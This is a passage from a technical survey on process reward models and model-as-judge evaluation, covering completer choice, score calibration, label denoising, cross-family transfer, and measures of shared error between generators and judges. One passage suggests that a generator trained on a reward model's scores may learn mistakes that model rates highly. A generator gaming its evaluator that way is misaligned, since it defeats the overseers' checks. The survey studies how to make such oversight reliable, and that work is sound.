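If the developer only wants to rank solutions, a uniform gap does no harm, because it leaves the order unchanged. An uneven gap can reverse the order. Suppose the completer succeeds 90% of the time from partial solution A and 70% from B, while the generator succeeds 40% of the time from A and 60% from B. The averages are still 80% and 50%, but the PRM scores A higher, even though the generator is more likely to succeed from B. A search that extends only the highest-scoring partial solutions would drop B. The gap disappears at the last step, because neither model has anything left to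 generate once the final answer is written.

Neither term depends on whether the step is correct, so the decomposition can detect a mismatch between the completer and the generator but not a mistake they share. If both tend to apply the false cosine identity after a sound step, they fail from that step at the same rate, and the second term is zero. A PRM that has learned the labels well then gives the sound step a low score, but its error by this measure is also close to zero.

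### Measured overestimation

Park and colleagues compared the scores of two existing PRMs with the success rates of several generators on the 500-problem MATH subset and on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Both PRMs tended to score too high, especially for weaker generators and harder problems. Some errors clustered near 1, which means the PRM gave a score close to 1 where the generator almost never succeeded.

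Qiao and colleagues tried to observe the two terms separately, using problems with images. On held-out problems like those in its training data, their PRM's errors were spread around zero. When they measured success with rollouts from a weak model, InternVL2.5-2B, the errors shifted upwards. The shift appeared on UniGeo, a geometry set in the PRM's training data, and was larger on MathVision, which was new to the PRM. UniGeo gives cleaner evidence of the gap between models, because some of the shift on MathVision may be the PRM's own error on unfamiliar problems.

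The main test used a stronger generator, InternVL3-8B, on four benchmarks. An ordinary PRM had a mean squared error of 0.209, so its scores were typically off by about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores that were too high accounted for 93% of the squared error. These figures combine both terms.

### Correcting the scores

The direct remedy is to measure the generator. Park and colleagues have it write solutions to a set of validation questions with known answers, then run rollouts by the same generator from each step. They replace the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and train that layer on the new data. For quantile $\beta$, the loss on a prediction $\hat r$ when the measured rate is $\tilde p$ is

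$$\beta\,\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, an overestimate is penalized nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. The true rate should therefore exceed the prediction about 90% of the time, which makes the prediction a cautious basis for choosing the number of samples. Each new generator needs its own calibration.

BayesianPRM, Qiao and colleagues' method, can work without rollouts from the generator. It puts 20 scoring heads on one shared network and trains a small second network to estimate how reliable each head is for a given partial solution. It then shifts weight towards the lower scores:

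$$w_m \propto w_m^{\text{rel}}\, e^{-r_m/\beta_2},$$

where $r_m$ is the score from head $m$, $w_m^{\text{rel}}$ its reliability weight, and $\beta_2$ is set by hand to 0.05. If two equally reliable heads give 0.8 and 0.6, the lower one gets 98% of the weight and the final score is about 0.60.

Qiao and colleagues compared these methods with InternVL3-8B as the generator. Some versions also had a calibration set labelled by that model's rollouts:

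| Method | Generator's rollouts used for calibration | Mean squared error | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | – | 54.3% |
| Ordinary PRM | No | 0.209 | 55.0% |
| BayesianPRM | No | 0.173 | 56.5% |
| Quantile regression | Yes | 0.167 | 56.0% |
| BayesianPRM | Yes | 0.123 | 56.8% |

Calibrating BayesianPRM on the generator's rollouts cut its squared error by more than a quarter but barely changed best-of-16 accuracy, as one would expect if selection depends mainly on ranking.

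The conservative weighting can only lower scores, so it is the wrong correction when the generator is stronger than the completer. It also works only where the heads disagree. All 20 heads share a network and learned from the same labels, so they can agree on a wrong score, which the weighting then leaves unchanged. Quantile regression is limited because it makes the PRM better at predicting what this generator will get right, including when the generator repairs a wrong step or fails after a sound one.

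Qiao and colleagues ran one test against human step labels, on the VisualProcessBench benchmark, where BayesianPRM raised F1 from 59.8 to 62.2. For every PRM they tested, they accepted steps that scored above 0.8. A method that lowers scores therefore accepts fewer steps, which may account for some of the gain.

### Four choices of completer

Corrections of this kind come after the labels exist. A developer who has yet to make them has four main options:

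| Completer | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | No gap in success rates, and only one model to run | Fails wherever the generator consistently fails |
| A stronger relative | Rejects fewer correct steps on hard problems | Repairs more wrong steps, overestimates the generator, and may share its mistakes |
| A model from another family | May make different mistakes | The gap may vary unpredictably from step to step |
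| A mixture | No single model's weaknesses dominate the labels | Success rates are on different scales, and mistakes common to all members remain |

In reinforcement learning there is a further argument against using the generator, one that has nothing to do with shared mistakes. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step for its progress, meaning the change in the completer's chance of success from before the step to after it. They add this, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, to the usual reward for a right final answer. For the generator, let $V$ be the chance of success before a step and $A$ the progress the step makes, so that the chance afterwards is $V + A$. If the generator is also the completer, the combined reward is

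$$(V + A) + \alpha A = V + (1+\alpha)A.$$

$V$ is the same whichever step the generator takes next, so it has no effect on the expected update. Using the generator's own rollouts therefore multiplies the expected update from final-answer rewards by $1+\alpha$, which makes it larger but doesn't change its direction.

Setlur and colleagues conclude that the completer should be a different model, and one that is neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong completer succeeds from almost any step and a very weak one from almost none, so in both cases measured progress is close to zero for good and bad steps alike. One way to get a completer of intermediate strength is to give the generator $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them is right. Suppose the generator succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% after a bad one:

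| Attempts $K$ | Success after good step | Success after bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 4 | 59% | 19% | 40 points |
| 8 | 83% | 34% | 50 points |
| 32 | 99.9% | 81% | 19 points |
| 64 | 100% | 96% | 4 points |

In their experiments too, moderate values of $K$ above 1 improved the generator most. The arithmetic is the same as for hard labels, so taking more rollouts per step has much the same effect as choosing a stronger completer.

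The completer must separate good steps from bad ones, and the progress measured from its rollouts must also correlate with the progress measured from the generator's, because a step that only the completer can build on doesn't help the generator. Setlur and colleagues call a completer that meets both conditions complementary. It can be weaker than the generator, and they report that weak completers substantially improved stronger generators. With Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, search guided by their PRMs was over 8% more accurate than reranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model. Using the PRMs as training rewards gave a gain of over 6% compared with outcome rewards.

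This is good evidence for choosing a completer by strength, but much weaker evidence about shared mistakes. A completer that is just the generator with $K$ attempts has no independent knowledge. If the generator always applies the same false identity after a correct step, its chance of success from that step is zero for every $K$. Setlur and colleagues also wanted correct final answers, and they argue that a generator may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. The best completer may be different for an evaluator meant to find wrong steps.

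Wang and colleagues found a simpler pattern in their hand-labelled GSM8K steps, with larger completers giving soft labels closer to the human ones. The two results are compatible, because the larger completers' extra ability may have removed more label errors than it added, as on ProcessBench, and because agreement with human labels is a different measure from usefulness in training.

### Dividing by the completer's success rate

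Mixing completers creates a problem of scale, since a soft label of 0.3 from a weak model may be better news about a step than 0.5 from a strong one. In SCAN, Ding and colleagues divide each soft label $c$ by the completer's success rate $s$ on the whole question, and cap the result at 1:

$$\hat c = \min\left(\frac{c}{s},\,1\right).$$

A strong completer that solves the question 80% of the time and succeeds from a certain step 60% of the time gives a corrected score of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. A weak completer with rates of 40% and 30% gives the same score. Ding and colleagues estimate $s$ from 64 or 128 attempts at each question. They use the corrected score only for the two steps just before the first step from which every rollout fails, because late labels are most likely there. They keep hard labels for all other steps.

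Dividing the success rate from a step by the completer's success rate from scratch can undo some false rejections caused by the completer's own habits. If a completer often applies the false cosine identity, it might solve the question 30% of the time both from scratch and from the sound second step, which gives that step a corrected score of 1. However, a wrong step that the same completer repairs 24% of the time gets 0.8. The formula assumes that a model's weakness lowers its success from every step in the same proportion, and the corrected score doesn't separate weakness on good steps from skill at repairing bad ones. The score also stays at zero when no rollout from the step succeeds.

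SCAN also leaves out questions that the model seldom solves. Ding and colleagues tested the whole denoising procedure on ProcessBench, where it cut the share of solutions with a wrong label from over half to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller improvement for Qwen fits the earlier finding that its late labels were concentrated on questions it usually solves, which the selection keeps. The selection has a drawback for detecting shared mistakes, because it removes questions on which the model makes the same mistake nearly every time and so leaves few examples of that mistake for training the evaluator.

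Ding and colleagues built a mixed dataset by adding 26,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 71,000 from Llama-3.2-3B to 101,000 from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Average ProcessBench F1 rose from 56.8 to 59.1. Nearly all of the gain was on easier problems. F1 rose from 73.8 to 80.9 on GSM8K and from 61.7 to 65.3 on MATH, but only from 45.2 to 45.9 on OlympiadBench, and it fell from 46.5 to 44.2 on Omni-MATH. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 69.1% to 70.1% on solutions by a Qwen model and from 56.6% to 57.2% on solutions by a Llama model.

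Ding and colleagues credit the greater diversity of the data, but the dataset also nearly doubled in size, and one of the added models was a stronger Qwen. More importantly, each of the three models completed and labelled only its own solutions, so the dataset gives no evidence on whether a Llama completer catches a Qwen model's mistakes, or the reverse.

### Using an evaluator on another family

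An evaluator trained on rollouts from one model family can still be useful for another. In *MASPRM*, Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs for teams of agents, where one agent might plan, a second solve and a third check the result. Each step is a message from one agent to others. They labeled the steps using rollouts by teams of Qwen2.5-1.5B agents and built the PRM on Qwen2.5-7B. They then replaced the agents with Llama-3.2-3B and kept the PRM unchanged.

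They used the PRM to guide a tree search, and compared it with guiding the search by how probable each message was under the agent that wrote it. The PRM's advantage in final-answer accuracy was:

| Benchmark | Qwen agents | Llama agents |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 20.4 points | 11.2 points |
| MATH | 9.3 points | 8.7 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.7 points | 13.0 points |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 9.0 points | 8.7 points |

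The advantage nearly halved on GSM8K but barely changed elsewhere. With Llama agents, the PRM also beat an outcome reward model of the same size, trained on the same Qwen rollouts, by 4.0 to 8.0 points. On average, changing the agents' family reduced the advantage by about 3 points, while training and testing the PRM on different datasets reduced it by about 6.

The training method probably helped, because Yazdani and colleagues trained the PRM to rank alternative messages that followed the same earlier messages. If one model's success rate is lower than another's by the same amount for all the alternatives, the ranking stays the same, so only uneven gaps can teach the PRM a wrong ranking. The team did not train a PRM on Llama rollouts for comparison, so part of the remaining advantage might be available only to an evaluator fitted to Llama. They also scored only final answers, so it's unclear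 whether the PRM approved wrong steps that Qwen and Llama both tend to make. The PRM would transfer well if it had learned what makes reasoning sound, but also if the two families had many mistakes in common.

An older result suggests that an evaluator may not transfer to every generator. Wang and colleagues paired generators and reward models of different sizes, and found that a large reward model greatly improved selection from a small generator's solutions, while a small reward model applied to a large generator did worse than a plain majority vote. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy kept rising with 70-billion-parameter reward models but fell with 7-billion-parameter ones, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the smaller reward model scores highly.

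Wang and colleagues' PRM also lost its advantage over majority voting when the generator improved. Before reinforcement learning, the PRM chose a right answer from 256 Mistral-7B solutions on 37.3% of the MATH subset, compared with 35.1% for the majority vote. After the generator had trained on rewards from a PRM of this kind, the PRM reached 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the PRM was too weak for the improved generator. Training may also have taught the generator to make mistakes that the PRM scores highly. The scores were still somewhat informative, since a vote weighted by them reached 43.5%.

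These findings are consistent with the transfer to Llama, where the 7B evaluator was more than twice the size of the agents. They don't show which completer to choose, because LLemma-7B made the training labels for reward models of every size. A developer can conclude from them that the evaluator should be at least as capable as the generator, whichever model does the rollouts.

None of these experiments tests whether a completer from another family gives better labels than an equally able one from the generator's family, because family either stayed the same or changed together with ability, size or the amount of data. A fair test would use two completers with similar success rates on the same questions, one related to the generator and one not. Both would label the same solutions, and their false acceptances and false rejections would be measured against human labels. A first estimate of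 how much relatedness affects label accuracy could come from splitting the results of Ding and colleagues' ProcessBench experiment by pair of families and comparing only questions that the completers solve about equally often.

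## Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

A labeller from another model family helps only if it errs on different steps from the generator. The rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of this because it mostly reflects their accuracy. Suppose two models err independently and each is right on 90% of yes-or-no items. They agree on 82% of the items, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If each were right on only half the items, they would agree on 50%.

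Agreement can even put pairs of models in the wrong order:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 60% |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 70% |
| Agreement if errors were independent | 82% | 52% |
| Items both models get wrong | 2% | 25% |

Pair A agrees more often, but pair B shares far more mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from error consistency, an older measure used to compare image classifiers with people. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (84 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 0.11 for pair A and (70 − 52)/(100 − 52) = 0.38 for pair B.

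### Three measures of shared error

One measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses it for multiple-choice questions. With four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. The measure can't distinguish between pairs of models when the only step labels are "correct" and "wrong", because two models that are both wrong about a step must have given it the same label, so every pair scores 100%. It is informative if the models must name the first wrong step, or if the developer compares the wrong final answers that their rollouts reach.

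Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), covers all items and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew one according to its probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{o\in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

where $D$ is the set of questions and $O(x)$ the options for question $x$. Chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would produce if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options:

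$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1},$$

where $\bar p_j$ is the average probability that model $j$ gives to the right option. CAPA is then

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies imply, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, give definite answers, and agree on 76% of the questions, their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.31. Unlike error consistency, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The two measures are the same for definite yes-or-no verdicts. If the models also have equal error rates, both measures equal the ordinary correlation between their errors.

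The most direct measure for labelling is how often both models accept something false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors on those claims. Then

$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

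The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

To apply this to labels, let the generator be model 1 and the labeller model 2. A generator that accepts the false cosine identity is likely to use it, and a labeller that accepts it too will pass the resulting step. The last column below shows how many of the false claims accepted by the generator the labeller would also accept:

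| Generator's error rate | Labeller's error rate | Correlation $\rho$ | False agreement | Share of the generator's errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 32% |

At a correlation of 0.36, a labeller that accepts 20% of false claims overall accepts almost half of the ones the generator gets wrong. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 helps, but halving the labeller's error rate helps about twice as much. The rate of false agreement can't exceed the lower of the two models' error rates, however similar the models are.

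### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options and the rate expected by chance is 13%. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. All pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than expected by chance.

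A regression then related this figure to what the two models have in common. Its coefficients imply the following changes:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not known for these models |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company and an architecture had more effect on how often two models made the same mistakes than both being fairly accurate. On HELM, accuracy mattered six times as much as company, although the regression couldn't separate out the effect of architecture. On both leaderboards, accurate models from different companies still shared many mistakes.

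Model names are also an unreliable way to tell which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, but Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are connected.

These percentages probably overstate shared misconceptions a little. When the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the true answer and be counted as making the same mistake, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, which raises agreement among all models. But a plausible mistake that passes from generator to labeller does the same harm whatever its cause.

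Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, both on a set of hard knowledge and reasoning questions and on a collection of reasoning tasks. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend. If the trend has continued, switching to a different model family adds less independence among today's strongest models than it did among the older models in these data.

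### Judging a similar model's answers

Shared mistakes inflate the scores a judge gives, even if the judge has no preference for related models. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company or architecture and used its answers as the answer key to grade the other models. Any model that made the same mistake as the judge got credit for it. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company or with its own architecture. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

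Goel and colleagues tested language models as judges of whether answers are correct. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in 14 fields, in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was higher (51% compared with 41%).

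Across models, the scores a judge gave correlated with its similarity to the model under test, at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation arises because good models resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation still ranged between 0.35 and 0.65 across judges and was lowest for Llama-3.3-70B. The data can't prove that similarity causes higher scores, because nobody made a model less similar while keeping its ability the same.

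A higher score is harmful only if it comes from accepting wrong answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured this directly with 37 models and nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku and several tests of knowledge. Models judged their own solutions, solutions by other members of their family, and solutions from other families. To compare the arrangements, Lu and colleagues use verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the generator's accuracy:

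$$\text{gain} = \Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted}) - \Pr(\text{right}).$$

The gain is the improvement in accuracy from sampling solutions until the judge accepts one, with no limit on attempts. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its right solutions. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of accepted solutions are right and the gain is 22 points. If it accepts half of the wrong ones, the gain falls to 13 points.

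Gains were smallest when models judged themselves and largest when they judged models from other families. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Lu and colleagues also compared the text of solutions by 12 models. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's, both within and across families. In the two Qwen generations they tested, training for reasoning raised false acceptances in self-judgement but improved judgement of other families.

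This is the best evidence here that family matters for checking solutions, but some of the difference may have other causes. The models from other families that a strong model is paired with are often weaker, so their mistakes may be easier to catch. Strong models also tend to check their work while solving, which leaves fewer mistakes for a second check to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The mistakes that remain after such checking are ones the model can't detect, so the same model will probably miss them again when used as the labeller.

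### Self-preference and real quality

Researchers first noticed this kind of problem as self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own text above text that people consider equally good.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models that are better at recognising their own text favour it more strongly. But a strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better.

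Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations for self-preference by using tasks with checkable answers. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. On mathematics, when only one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because the model was seldom wrong. If its answer is right in 96 of 100 such comparisons and it nearly always picks its own, about 96% of its choices are correct.

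The first figure is reassuring for someone ranking models, but the 86% matters more for a labeller, which has to find the generator's mistakes. Stronger models tended to be worse in this respect, at least on mathematics and factual questions. Chen and colleagues found that judges did better when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most such results don't show that judges prefer their own answers. A judge that answered a question wrongly may be unsure which answer is right, and may pick wrong answers whoever wrote them. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judges' behaviour on these substitutes accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference,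 and half of the results lost statistical significance. With this control, they also found little evidence that having the judge reason before its verdict reduces the bias.

The remainder grew with model size among Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. Judges with up to 3 billion parameters had no excess preference for their own inferior answers, but the excess was 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion.

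The control tests only whether a labeller favours its own answers. A labeller that accepts another model's wrong answer as readily as its own shows no such preference, but the wrong answer still gets a good label. Models often agree when they are wrong, so the substitute may even contain the same mistake. In that case, the control subtracts some of the shared error that the evaluator's builder wants to measure.

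A judge's preference for related models is separate from shared mistakes, and it is easy to measure badly. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare responses from all four, with no judge seeing its own output. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes bias with response quality. Qwen looks strongly biased (16 points) and Yi looks neutral, mainly because Qwen's responses were the best and Yi's the worst. *Who Judges Matters* instead holds the responses fixed and changes the judge. The Yi judge gave Yi's responses 49.7% support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. By this measure, every family's judge favoured its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

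Controlling for quality with human verdicts didn't shrink the effect. Familiarity seems to explain much of it, because judges favored text that was more predictable to them, and controlling for this reduced the family coefficient by 61%. Most of the requests were open-ended, so the result concerns taste at least as much as correctness.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion even for a single judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tests judges on medical answers. In that test, the GPT model Terra gave its own answers lower raw scores than other judges gave them, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. This happened because Terra scored strictly in general and scored competing answers more strictly than its own.

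### Training on a relative's labels

An evaluator inherits mistakes through training, so it matters whether a model learns less from a labeller that resembles it. Goel and colleagues tested this on 15 language tasks by training three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four smaller ones. The students gained less on tasks where they were initially more similar to the labeller (a correlation of −0.85). The correlation remained but weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the accuracy gap between student and labeller.

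The students did not copy all of the labeller's errors. Goel and colleagues also trained a version of each student on true labels to measure its capability. On items that this version got right and the labeller got wrong, the student trained on the labeller's labels was still right 71.9% of the time. A capable base model can evidently avoid reproducing many label errors. It is less likely to avoid those it would have made anyway, which is why a PRM whose base model is related to the labeller is a concern.

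*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a longer chain, in which one model writes training text for a student and a related model then judges the student. The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on responses by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had those same three models compare the resulting students. Their score is the amount by which a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average win rate under the two judges, as a percentage of that average. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

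For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the judge became less closely related to the source of the training data:

| Relation between the data's source and the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

"Same family" is therefore too crude a description. The effect was nearly as large when one model descended directly from the other as when the two were the same model, but it was small when one came from an older series by the same company. Even using the same model did not always produce the effect, which was almost absent when GPT-4o was paired with Llama 3.3 (−0.1% and 1.7% for the two students).

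Two further results suggest that step labels would carry less of this bias than written responses. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. It also fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the related model supplied only preferences between pairs of responses, which is closer to what a labeller supplies. Much of the original effect came from surface features. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style, the score for students of GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A PRM trained on correct-or-wrong labels has less opportunity to learn a labeller's style, though it can still learn which mistakes the labeller misses.

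### False agreement within and across families

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether crossing families reduces the number of false claims that two models both accept. They used 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and claims from five datasets. They read each model's verdict in two ways, from its text output and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The comparison of families uses two kinds of probe:

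| | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for both probes, but false agreement fell by only 0.9 points for one and rose by 0.5 points for the other. This is partly because two families had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs, which raised false agreement among those pairs.

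Leaving out those two families removed the accuracy difference. False agreement was then 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with the mass-mean probe, and 8.4% in both cases with the logistic probe. The small gap with the mass-mean probe disappeared when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models a developer picks matters much more than whether they share a family.

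Accuracy had a larger effect. When the share of claims accepted was held equal, replacing text outputs with mass-mean probes cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the $p_1p_2$ term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the text outputs' errors.

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues derive a lower bound on the false-agreement rate without this knowledge. They pair each claim with a complement so that exactly one of the two is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept both claims share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens is the lower bound.

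Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the bound certifies 6% without any labels. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim and so doesn't contradict itself. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and look just like agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip and prove that unlabelled verdicts can't reveal it, because swapping which claim is true leaves the verdicts unchanged.

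The check misses mistakes that both models make consistently, which is a serious gap for step labels. If the generator and labeller both have the cosine identity wrong, they will accept "$\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ-\theta)$ for every angle" and reject "this fails for some angle", and the check will find nothing. The bound mostly catches a tendency to say yes. After correcting for that tendency, it captured 30% to 78% of the false agreement between text outputs, depending on the dataset, but as little as 5% for probes. It also requires pairs of complementary statements in which exactly one is true, and a model that writes them may get some wrong.

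Gorbett and colleagues then tried to find the individual shared errors among claims that both models accepted. A detector trained on labelled examples ranked a shared error above a true claim 82% of the time with mass-mean probes on familiar data, but only 64% of the time on datasets it had not seen. Using both models' activations gave no advantage over using those of the better model alone. A more accurate probe worked best, ranking a shared error above a true claim 90% of the time.

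### How many independent votes a panel holds

A developer who distrusts any single labeller may use several and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine judges from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The key was the majority verdict of 100 people. If the average error correlation between $k$ judges is $\bar\rho$, the effective number of votes is

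$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6 (1/0.391). The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. This limits the usefulness of any filter that keeps only labels on which several models agree.

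Model family explained little of the correlation. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.436, compared with 0.389 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. But the panel had only two same-family pairs, so its estimate of the family effect is weak. Some items were also ambiguous, and judges that all disagreed with the human majority may have been applying the same reasonable reading. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, though, the panel was worth only 2.7 effective votes.

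*SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling product data, reports a larger family effect. Its 21 judge configurations had an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a new prompt for an existing family helped less than adding a new family, as expected if some same-family pairs differ only in their prompt. This panel outperformed all of its members, while Kohli's panel barely matched its best member. Voting can therefore help even when there are few effective votes, but most of the benefit then comes from a handful of judges.

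Even a different type of judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The comparison used 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks with human labels. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched 50.3% of the time. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a fast language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen using the labels. Some of this overlap may come from shared conventions, because most of the benchmarks used rating scales and the judges generally rated lower than people did.

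### Family or accuracy

These results disagree less about whether family matters than about how much. The false-agreement formula puts the correlations on one scale. The table below assumes a generator and a labeller that each accept 20% of false claims. Its last column shows how accurate a labeller from the generator's own family would have to be to do as well as one from another family with a 20% error rate:

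| Source of the correlations | Same family | Different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families | Error rate at which a same-family labeller does equally well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.436 | 0.389 | 11.0% | 10.2% | 18% |
| Gorbett and colleagues (mass-mean probe) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.2% | 15% |
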